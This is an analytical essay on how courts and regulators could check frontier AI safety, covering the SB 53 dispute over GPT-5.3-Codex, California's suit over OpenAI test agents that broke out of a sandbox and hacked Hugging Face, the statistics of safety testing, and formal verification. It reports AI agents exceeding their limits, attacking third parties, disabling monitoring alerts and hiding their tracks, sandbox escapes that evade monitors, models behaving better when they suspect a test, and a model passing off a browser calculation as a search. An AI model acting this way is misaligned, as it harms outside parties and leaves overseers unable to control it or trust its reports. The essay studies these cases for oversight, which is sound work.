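SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and within six weeks a watchdog group had accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of breaking it. A more serious dispute followed that summer, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another firm's computers. The public record consists mainly of accusations and OpenAI's replies. Two disputes are too few to predict how courts will treat these laws, but they give some idea of which questions a judge could answer from the evidence.

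### A disputed condition in OpenAI's framework

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to classify its models' risks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The rating means roughly that the model codes well enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks, especially if it is automated or used at scale.

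OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. If the framework required them for this model, OpenAI would have broken SB 53, which requires it to follow its own framework.

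OpenAI replied that the framework did not require the extra safeguards. According to the safety report it published with the model, a "high" cybersecurity rating calls for them only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for a long time without human help. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, which measure something easier to test that OpenAI expects to accompany autonomy, and that its internal experts had confirmed the result. But OpenAI has said that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy.

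These two readings would lead to different trials. Everyone agrees that the model had the "high" rating. If that rating alone triggers the duty, as the Midas Project argues, a court only has to decide whether the safeguards were in place, and OpenAI's records should show whether they were. If the duty also depends on autonomy, the court also has to decide whether the model was autonomous, which nobody knows how to measure definitively.

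Courts are well equipped to choose between the readings. A judge would look at the disputed sentence in context, and perhaps at drafts and emails from before the dispute. Two judges could still disagree, partly because a frontier AI framework resembles both a contract and a penal law, since a company writes it and the state can impose penalties for breaking it. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to read an unclear penal law in the defendant's favour. An appeal court could settle the approach in a single ruling, which would leave later judges much less to disagree about.

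The Midas Project argues that even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model. This is a strong point, because a promise does little to restrain a developer in a difficult case if the developer may resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on release day. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the text was ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". But a stricter approach to ambiguity would have achieved little here, because SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks. OpenAI could probably have added the autonomy condition and then released the same model with the same safeguards.

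### The condition nobody could measure

If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the Attorney General would normally have to prove that the model more likely than not had long-range autonomy. The Midas Project points out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is relevant evidence, but a model can lead a benchmark just by beating its rivals, so the lead doesn't prove that the model has crossed the framework's threshold, particularly if the framework doesn't express that threshold as a score.

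OpenAI's proxy tests have a similar weakness. Suppose that before seeing the results, a judge thinks the model is as likely to have long-range autonomy as to lack it, and that the tests clear 90 per cent of models that lack it but also 30 per cent of those that have it. If the tests clear this model, the probability that it is autonomous is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.90), or 25 per cent. The judge should rule for OpenAI, since the model is probably not autonomous, but there would still be a one-in-four chance that it needed safeguards it didn't have.

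These figures are invented, and no court could replace them with well-established ones. Finding out how often the proxies are wrong would require comparing them with a reliable measure of autonomy, which OpenAI says it lacks. An expert could still testify that the proxies are sensible, and a judge could find that OpenAI had reasonable grounds for relying on them. That finding would be about the company's conduct, which is easier to establish than the model's abilities.

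The wording of the promise would also matter. A promise to apply the safeguards "if the model is autonomous" depends on a fact about the model, while a promise to apply them "if our experts judge the model to be autonomous" depends on what the experts decided, which a court can establish from minutes and testimony. The second version is easier to check, but it protects the public only if the experts are right. Both versions also allow a release without safeguards when nobody can tell whether the model is autonomous. A developer could instead promise to apply the safeguards unless it had ruled autonomy out, which would require them in cases of doubt.

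In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny to Nolan that it was investigating. At the end of September, the office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was continuing to monitor the AI industry's compliance with California laws. By then, its formal investigation of OpenAI concerned a different event.

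### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). The company's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one, had escaped from an isolated testing environment and then broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

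California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental models took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. The state accuses OpenAI of deliberately leaving out or removing, during training and experiments, protections that it builds into its public models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other parties' resources. According to the state, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

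OpenAI itself disclosed the intrusion, so the main dispute is about blame. The state argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public by promising strict control and constant monitoring.

Part of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's disclosure in October that agents deployed internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a later OpenAI research report, which found that models get harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures are useful to regulators, but a developer whose reports are quoted against it in court may publish less in future.

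### More than 80 losses of control

The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta as calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". The complaint alleges, a little more specifically, that OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Even if the count is accurate, it does not give a failure rate without the number of tests OpenAI ran. Eighty losses of control would be one in a thousand if OpenAI ran 80,000 tests, but one in a million if it ran 80 million. The count also leaves out any incident OpenAI failed to notice, which matters if the company missed the warning signs before July. A single incident can also involve hundreds of agents, as the Hugging Face attack did.

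The incidents may also differ greatly in seriousness. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said most of the cases the company had identified were of low severity and had little or no impact, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), a digest of Guardian and BBC reports. Both sides could be right, since most of the 80 incidents could have been trivial even if OpenAI's containment was too weak for the models it was testing.

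The figure also illustrates how little SB 53 requires developers to report. An incident has to be reported as a loss of control only if somebody is hurt or killed, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of the incidents in that category. The law's separate category for deception might cover some of them. According to Bot Mutiny, the BBC reported that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to cover their tracks. But lawyers could argue at length over whether this met the category's other conditions, such as a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

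### The state's two legal grounds

Bonta's first ground is public nuisance, broadly an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The complaint cites section 3494 of California's Civil Code, which allows public authorities to have a nuisance removed. His second ground is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Both laws are much older than the AI industry, and neither mentions frontier models.

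The complaint does not cite SB 53 among the statutes in its caption or mention it in its introduction, which suggests that the state is not seeking the penalties that SB 53 provides. The state could still use a violation of SB 53 to support its unfair-competition claim, because the "unlawful" branch of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other statutes. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke were part of its published framework, breaking them could violate SB 53.

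There are plausible reasons for choosing the older laws. SB 53 provides for fines, but Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works. According to Boone, Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky, and the complaint asks for civil penalties. Under the older laws, the state can also avoid arguing about whether OpenAI's tests posed a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. It can argue instead that breaking into other people's computers is harmful enough on its own.

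The claim that OpenAI misled the public is probably the easier one for a court to check. A judge can compare what the company said about monitoring with its logs, staff messages and security records from the same period. But if the promises were false, OpenAI could correct the deception by promising less, without making its tests any safer.

The nuisance claim bears more directly on safety, but it is harder to decide. The court would have to judge whether OpenAI's testing put the public at an unreasonable risk. New York's deleted ban on risky releases would have raised a similar question, but the California judge would have the advantage of evidence from an intrusion that has already happened. In the terms of the same-record argument, the harm distinguishes this testing environment from a safe one that looked equally secure on paper. Two judges could still disagree about how much precaution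 was reasonable.

If the state wins, the remedy will raise the problem again. A judge can't just order OpenAI to test its models safely, because an injunction has to be specific enough for the company to know what it must do. The order might require particular barriers between test systems and the internet, or human review of certain alerts, and a court could check whether OpenAI had complied. But somebody would still have to work out whether those measures would contain the next generation of models. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that groups such as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. An order that only copied common practice might therefore achieve little.

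### OpenAI's reply and the missing records

OpenAI's main public response is that California "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri told Boone that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework to identify when agents depart from its instructions or goals. According to Bot Mutiny, the BBC noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had also disclosed similar attacks by their models. These disclosures make it less likely that OpenAI was uniquely careless, but they don't show that its precautions were adequate. The whole industry could equally have been testing dangerous models without enough protection.

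The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has revealed. Bonta's office served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The complaint says that OpenAI has so far answered the office's subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says that it has been transparent and responsive. In a lawsuit, the state can ask the judge to order OpenAI to produce its records. SB 53, the state's AI safety law, gives the office that receives incident reports no comparable express power. The suit may therefore produce better evidence about OpenAI's safeguards than SB 53 would have, but the state brought it only because something had already gone wrong.

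The case is still at an early stage. Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the Guardian's or the BBC's coverage by 17 November, and no sign that OpenAI had answered the complaint in court. Five days later, Bonta used his newsletter to repeat the state's accusation that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Those reports describe no court finding on that accusation.

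### Related suits

Others have also turned to general laws. In August, a group of state attorneys general wrote that OpenAI might have violated "consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", according to MLex, a legal news service. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

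Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, relies on a more precise standard in its 29 September suit against OpenAI. The suit uses California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group also cites a new section of the Civil Code, in force since January, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

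Under the new section, a court does not have to decide whether the agents acted on their own. But the nonprofit still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, which may be difficult if the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. The court might have to decide whether it is enough that OpenAI knew its models were capable of such an attack and ran the tests anyway.

Florida's suit, filed on 1 June, predates the incident and concerns ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten counts, five of them under the state's law against unfair and deceptive practices. The others are negligence, gross negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, and strict liability for a defective design and for failing to warn users. Strict liability comes closest to a standard for the system itself, because a careful company can still be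 liable for a defective product. It would be harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents ran on experimental models that OpenAI had not put on the market.

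## How much can testing prove about future behaviour?

OpenAI defended its release of GPT-5.3-Codex partly with test results, which a court could check fairly easily. The court could use logs to confirm which tests the company ran, on which version of the model, and how the model scored. A second laboratory could repeat many of the tests. The court would find it much harder to decide what those results imply about the model's behaviour in conversations and tasks after release.

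### The rule of three

Suppose a developer runs a model n times and sees no failures. Call the unknown probability of failure on any one run p. If the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the p that would produce it only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

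Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. If n trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the developer saw one failure, the 95 per cent bound is about 4.7/n.

The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. A judge wants to know how probable it is that the rate is below the bound, and that also depends on what the judge believed before seeing the record. A judge who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would then be about 95 per cent sure that the true rate is below the bound.

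A bound of 1 in 10 million on the failure rate requires 30 million clean trials. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the bound allows anywhere from zero to 100 expected failures a day. A hundred failures a day would matter little if they were rude answers, but would be a disaster if they gave people expert help with a pathogen. Lowering the bound to one failure a day takes three billion clean trials, equal to three days of worldwide use. The same ratio holds for any period, so a developer that wants to rule out more than one expected failure in a year has to test the model on three years' worth of use.

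Running 30 million trials might be affordable for short chats, but not for agents that work for hours. At ten dollars a task, the trials would cost $300 million. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes sharply rising computing costs and testers who get far less time with models before release.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs that must almost never fail, such as flight controls. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Hardware engineers can avoid the wait by testing parts separately. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion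 hours. Butler and Finelli argued that this method doesn't work for software, because separately written programs can contain the same mistake, and proving that they fail independently would take as long as the original test. The same objection applies to a developer that uses one AI model to monitor another, since both may have learned the same errors from similar data.

American roads saw about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates that a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A company can collect miles faster by carrying passengers, but then the public takes part in the test.

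### What the bound assumes

The rule of three is valid only if the trials are independent, they come from the same population as real use, the system stays the same, and nobody is looking for ways to make it fail. General-purpose models make all of these conditions hard to meet.

A developer can easily produce 30 million test prompts by rewording 30,000 scenarios a thousand times each. But a model that handles one wording well will probably handle most of the others, so the trials aren't independent. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a cluster are. With m = 1,000 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 30 million prompts are equivalent to about 300,000 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10 million to roughly 1 in 100,000.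 Failures in use also come in clusters, because every copy of a model has the same weights and an input that makes one copy fail may make all of them fail at around the same time.

Test prompts also have to resemble real ones, even in apparently trivial ways. Levy and Perl cite a finding that minor changes of syntax make leading language models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Differences between groups of users can be larger. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined real sessions with AI coding agents for severe cases of an agent weakening the review of its work without permission. The rate was 1.9 per cent in 4,990 sessions from a public collection, and 0.0 per cent after rounding in 3,671 sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Even if Transluce had no cases, the rule of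 three would put the upper bound on its rate at 0.08 per cent, less than a twentieth of the public collection's rate. The two groups may have used different models for different work, and a court that had seen only Transluce's figures could not have known how much those differences mattered.

The system also changes over time. OpenAI deployed four versions of its GPT-5 reasoning model between August 2025 and March 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked misbehaviour by these models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* and found that the rates often varied more while a single version was in use than between versions, partly because OpenAI also changed the standing instructions that the models receive. Strictly, each change restarts the count of trials without a failure. A court would have to decide how much a developer may alter a model before the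 old results stop applying to it.

Adversaries are the biggest threat to the bound that testing puts on the failure rate. Random testing will almost certainly miss a flaw that affects one prompt in ten billion. But if somebody finds that prompt and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day, and the failure rate under random use no longer predicts how often the system will fail.

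The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had models try to break out of simulated *sandboxes*, environments that restrict what a program can reach. A monitor checked the models' actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reported that in the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex steps.

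If testers catch only 55 per cent of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to about 5.5/n. A regulator could accept that if the share of failures caught were known and stable. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on AISI's tests, finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

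### Does prediction need a causal theory?

A regulator testing an AI system sees a few cases and has to draw conclusions about all the others. Stanovsky and colleagues think that a larger sample alone would not justify this step. In their view, the regulator needs a theory of cause and effect that identifies which features of a case matter, such as the physics behind crash tests. Drug trials rely on theory too. Pharmacologists know that body weight affects how a drug works, so they recruit patients of different weights, and doctors can apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

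Training makes a deep learning model use any correlation that improves its results in training, including accidental ones. Stanovsky and colleagues cite models that answered "yes" to every question containing the words "Do you see a", and models that classified all sports pictures as people playing tennis. They argue that testers who don't know which features a model relies on can't choose a representative set of questions, however large the set is.

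They anticipate the objection that medicine is uncertain too, and acknowledge that regulated drugs have side effects no one can explain. They reply that drug regulators use the best causal theory available and revise it after each surprise, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise.

Random sampling is more useful than this reply implies. A pollster can estimate an election result without knowing why anyone votes as they do, and the rule of three doesn't depend on any physics or biology. Random selection works because every feature, including those nobody has thought of, tends to appear in the sample about as often as in the population. The talking toy that refused only requests containing the word "help" passed because a regulator had written the questions. In a large random sample of what children say to such toys, some dangerous requests would not have contained that word, and the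 toy would have failed.

A theory is needed when use differs from the sample, for example when doctors want to give children a drug tested only on adults. The argument therefore holds for tests whose results a regulator wants to apply to new users, new tools or new kinds of attack. Drug trials have the same weakness with rare harms. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure can't exclude a rate of 1 in 1,000, which is one reason regulators keep watching drugs after approval.

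Stanovsky and colleagues also argue that a benchmark built from real interactions would soon lose its value, because developers would keep modifying their models until they passed. The risk is real, and a court can estimate it. If each unsafe version of a model has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck and a developer submits 20 of them, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A judge should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested. A developer can avoid the problem by freezing the model before drawing a fresh random sample of interactions.

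### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tested whether it can forecast a new model's misbehaviour before release. Williams and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had the new model write one instead. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tools. OpenAI used the share of bad replies as its forecast and compared it with the rate in real use after the release.

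Tests of deep learning can be informative without a causal theory, as the forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) show. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The typical error was a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed substantially, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, in the categories where the two could be compared.

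The results were more mixed for GPT-5.4, where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that nothing would change since the previous model. It also badly underestimated what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where a model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. If a law had set the limit at 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed before release and broken the law afterwards. Williams and colleagues traced most of the error to differences between the replay and the real product, and calculated that a perfect replay would have kept the largest error to about a factor of 2.5.

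Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. An independent laboratory could therefore check a developer's forecast, at least roughly, without seeing private conversations.

The method doesn't help with rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure could occur nearly 5,000 times daily without being measured. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a million replays. To find rare failures, OpenAI still relies on people and programs that try to provoke them. This can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen.

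### A certificate in two stages

In the first stage of Levy and Perl's proposed certificate, a public authority publishes δ, the acceptable failure probability, and ε (epsilon), which defines how far inputs may vary while the system must still work. In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. For a system that recognises images, the test works roughly as follows:

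1. Draw random images that the system classifies correctly, such as street scenes with a pedestrian.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of each image, within the limits set by ε, and record how confident the system is in its most likely wrong answer.
3. Check that these scores follow a bell curve, adjusting them mathematically if they don't. Use the curve to calculate the probability that an alteration will produce a wrong answer.
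4. Average the results over all the images, and add a margin for sampling error. Levy and Perl take the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average.

Levy and Perl illustrate the scheme with an automatic emergency brake that uses a camera to detect pedestrians. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and divide it among failures caused by glare, scratches on the lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They weight each cause by how often it arises, so a rare cause can have a looser limit than a constant one. They do not report a measured failure rate for any brake, and they leave certification of a real system to future work.

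Probably no developer could obtain this certificate, because the test would need too many images. With Hoeffding's inequality, a margin of t at 99 per cent confidence requires about 4.6 ÷ (2t²) images. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, that is 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years at a million images a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative, so systems that are safe enough may fail the test. A sharper formula would still require at least a few billion images.

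A developer can use a bell curve to estimate the probability of events far rarer than any in the sample, but the estimate relies on the curve being accurate where there is no data. In a sample of 1,000 scores, the most extreme one usually lies a little over three standard deviations from the average, while a one-in-a-billion event lies about six away. In one check against exact results, on text with random typing errors, the method was off by 0.17 percentage points. That is excellent for most purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than one in a billion.

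The test also starts from images that the system already classifies correctly. A brake that overlooked one pedestrian in a hundred on a clear day could still pass, because those pedestrians would never be in the sample. A regulator would need a separate test for ordinary accuracy. Levy and Perl also warn that random alterations may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and the test would then certify an unsafe system.

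The scheme is much more convincing for modest targets. A margin of one in a thousand needs 2.3 million images, which a manufacturer could manage. The scheme could work well for a single-purpose camera if the public accepts a limit of that size. It suits a general-purpose chatbot much less well, because an authority would have to define ε for every conversation people might have with it.

### Models that suspect a test

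A pill has the same chemistry in a clinical trial as it does at home, but language models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently. Some car makers once programmed their engines to do this in emissions tests, whereas a language model may do it without anyone having programmed it to.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) presented results from tests of unreleased models. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model identified the exact web-research test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

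A very cautious court might count only the runs in which a model showed no suspicion of being tested. If a developer had 30 million clean trials and the model showed suspicion in 96 per cent of them, 1.2 million would remain. The upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 400,000, or from 100 possible failures a day to 2,500. Even 1.2 million might be too many to count, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

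A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. This was a quick experiment with a single artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would have understated its cheating nearly fivefold.

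OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in similar real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference by itself, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 92 per cent of the time when told that a test measured whether it respected warnings, but only 18 per cent when told that the same test measured resistance to *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads).

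This is a problem for checking compliance in court as well as for safety. Two honest laboratories could give the same model the same task, describe its purpose differently, and report opposite results. A regulator could make the results repeatable by prescribing the exact wording, but somebody would still have to show which wording best predicts behaviour in real use. A judge also cannot correct the scores by lowering them all by a fixed amount, because the error has no consistent direction.

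Developers could help by measuring how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and publishing the results. Anthropic reported that in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, an outsider can't tell how far to trust the rest of the audit.

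A failed test deserves more weight than a pass, even if the model thought the situation was simulated. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even though the model believed it was in a simulation. A developer that dismissed a failure because "the model knew it was a test" would have to explain why the model couldn't mistake a real situation for a test.

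Replayed conversations are much harder for a model to recognise as tests than traditional test tasks are. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of them as tests, against 5.4 per cent of real conversations and nearly 100 per cent of traditional test tasks. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to take over a server or help make a biological weapon. Testers have to stage such a chance to see what the model would do with it, and the more dangerous the chance, the harder it is to make it look real without creating the danger.

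## Can a mathematical proof supply the guarantee?

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought of. *Formal verification* means proving that a computer system does what it should. Engineers have used it for decades on microchips and railway signals, and AI has recently made it much cheaper.

### Specification, model and proof

Engineers start with a *formal specification*, a mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. They also need a model, which here means a mathematical description of the system and the surroundings that affect it. They then prove that the specification holds in the model.

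For the machine interlock described earlier, the specification might be "the motor never starts while the guard is open". The model would represent the circuit, on the assumption that the guard's sensor always works. A proof would then show that no sequence of inputs can start the motor with the guard open. If the sensor sticks, that assumption is false and the motor may start with the guard open, even though the proof is still correct.

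Engineers usually write such proofs in a language like Lean or Rocq, and a program called a proof checker confirms that every step follows. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that AI models are well suited to writing these proofs even though they make things up, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. The checker is a small program that experts have verified.

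Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how far machine-checked proof can go. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of the theorem was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, in 11 days. That version has 13 million lines, which is too long for a judge to read, but anyone can run the checker on it.

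A machine-checked proof is close to ideal evidence because opposing experts who run the same checker on the same file will get the same answer, whereas they often disagree about what a test result means. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, defines formal techniques by this checkability, mostly counting a technique as formal only if it produces something that "a second, independent tool could check".

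A court would still need an expert to read the theorem and its assumptions. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a developer who assumed that a sensor was both on and off could prove any system safe, and a proof checker would accept the proof. Lean and Rocq can list the unproved axioms behind a theorem, but somebody has to judge whether those axioms and the conditions written into the theorem are reasonable.

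### A network small enough to prove

Suppose a tiny neural network sets the power of a heater from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its two internal units use a function called *ReLU*, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The heater's power is y = h₁ − h₂ kilowatts. The specification is that y stays between 0 and 2 for all possible readings.

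The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1. Therefore y is at most 2 − 0 = 2 and at least 0 − 1 = −1. This proves the upper limit for infinitely many readings, which no number of tests could do.

The calculation doesn't prove the lower limit because it allows for h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at the same time, although no pair of readings produces that combination. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes" when they overestimate ranges too much, but finds that they work well in practice.

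Splitting the problem into two cases completes the proof:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, then y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which is never negative.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, then h₂ = 0 and y = x₁ + x₂, which is never negative either.

Each additional unit can double the number of cases. Researchers often test verification tools on a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 units. Such a network could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The tools avoid checking most of these individually by using quick range calculations to settle large groups at once, and they split a group only when the result is inconclusive.

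### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. Rice's theorem therefore rules out a universal safety checker. Someone can still prove that a particular program is safe, although people sometimes cite the theorem as showing that nobody can.

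A statute can require the developer to supply a proof and bar any system that comes without one, so it doesn't need a universal checker either. This would bar some safe systems because nobody could find a proof, but no unsafe system could pass if the specification and model were right.

The theorem also applies to programs with unlimited memory. A language model of fixed size, which reads prompts of limited length and calculates with a limited number of digits, has a finite number of possible inputs. A computer could in principle try them all, but the earlier count showed that even short prompts are far too numerous to test in a practical amount of time.

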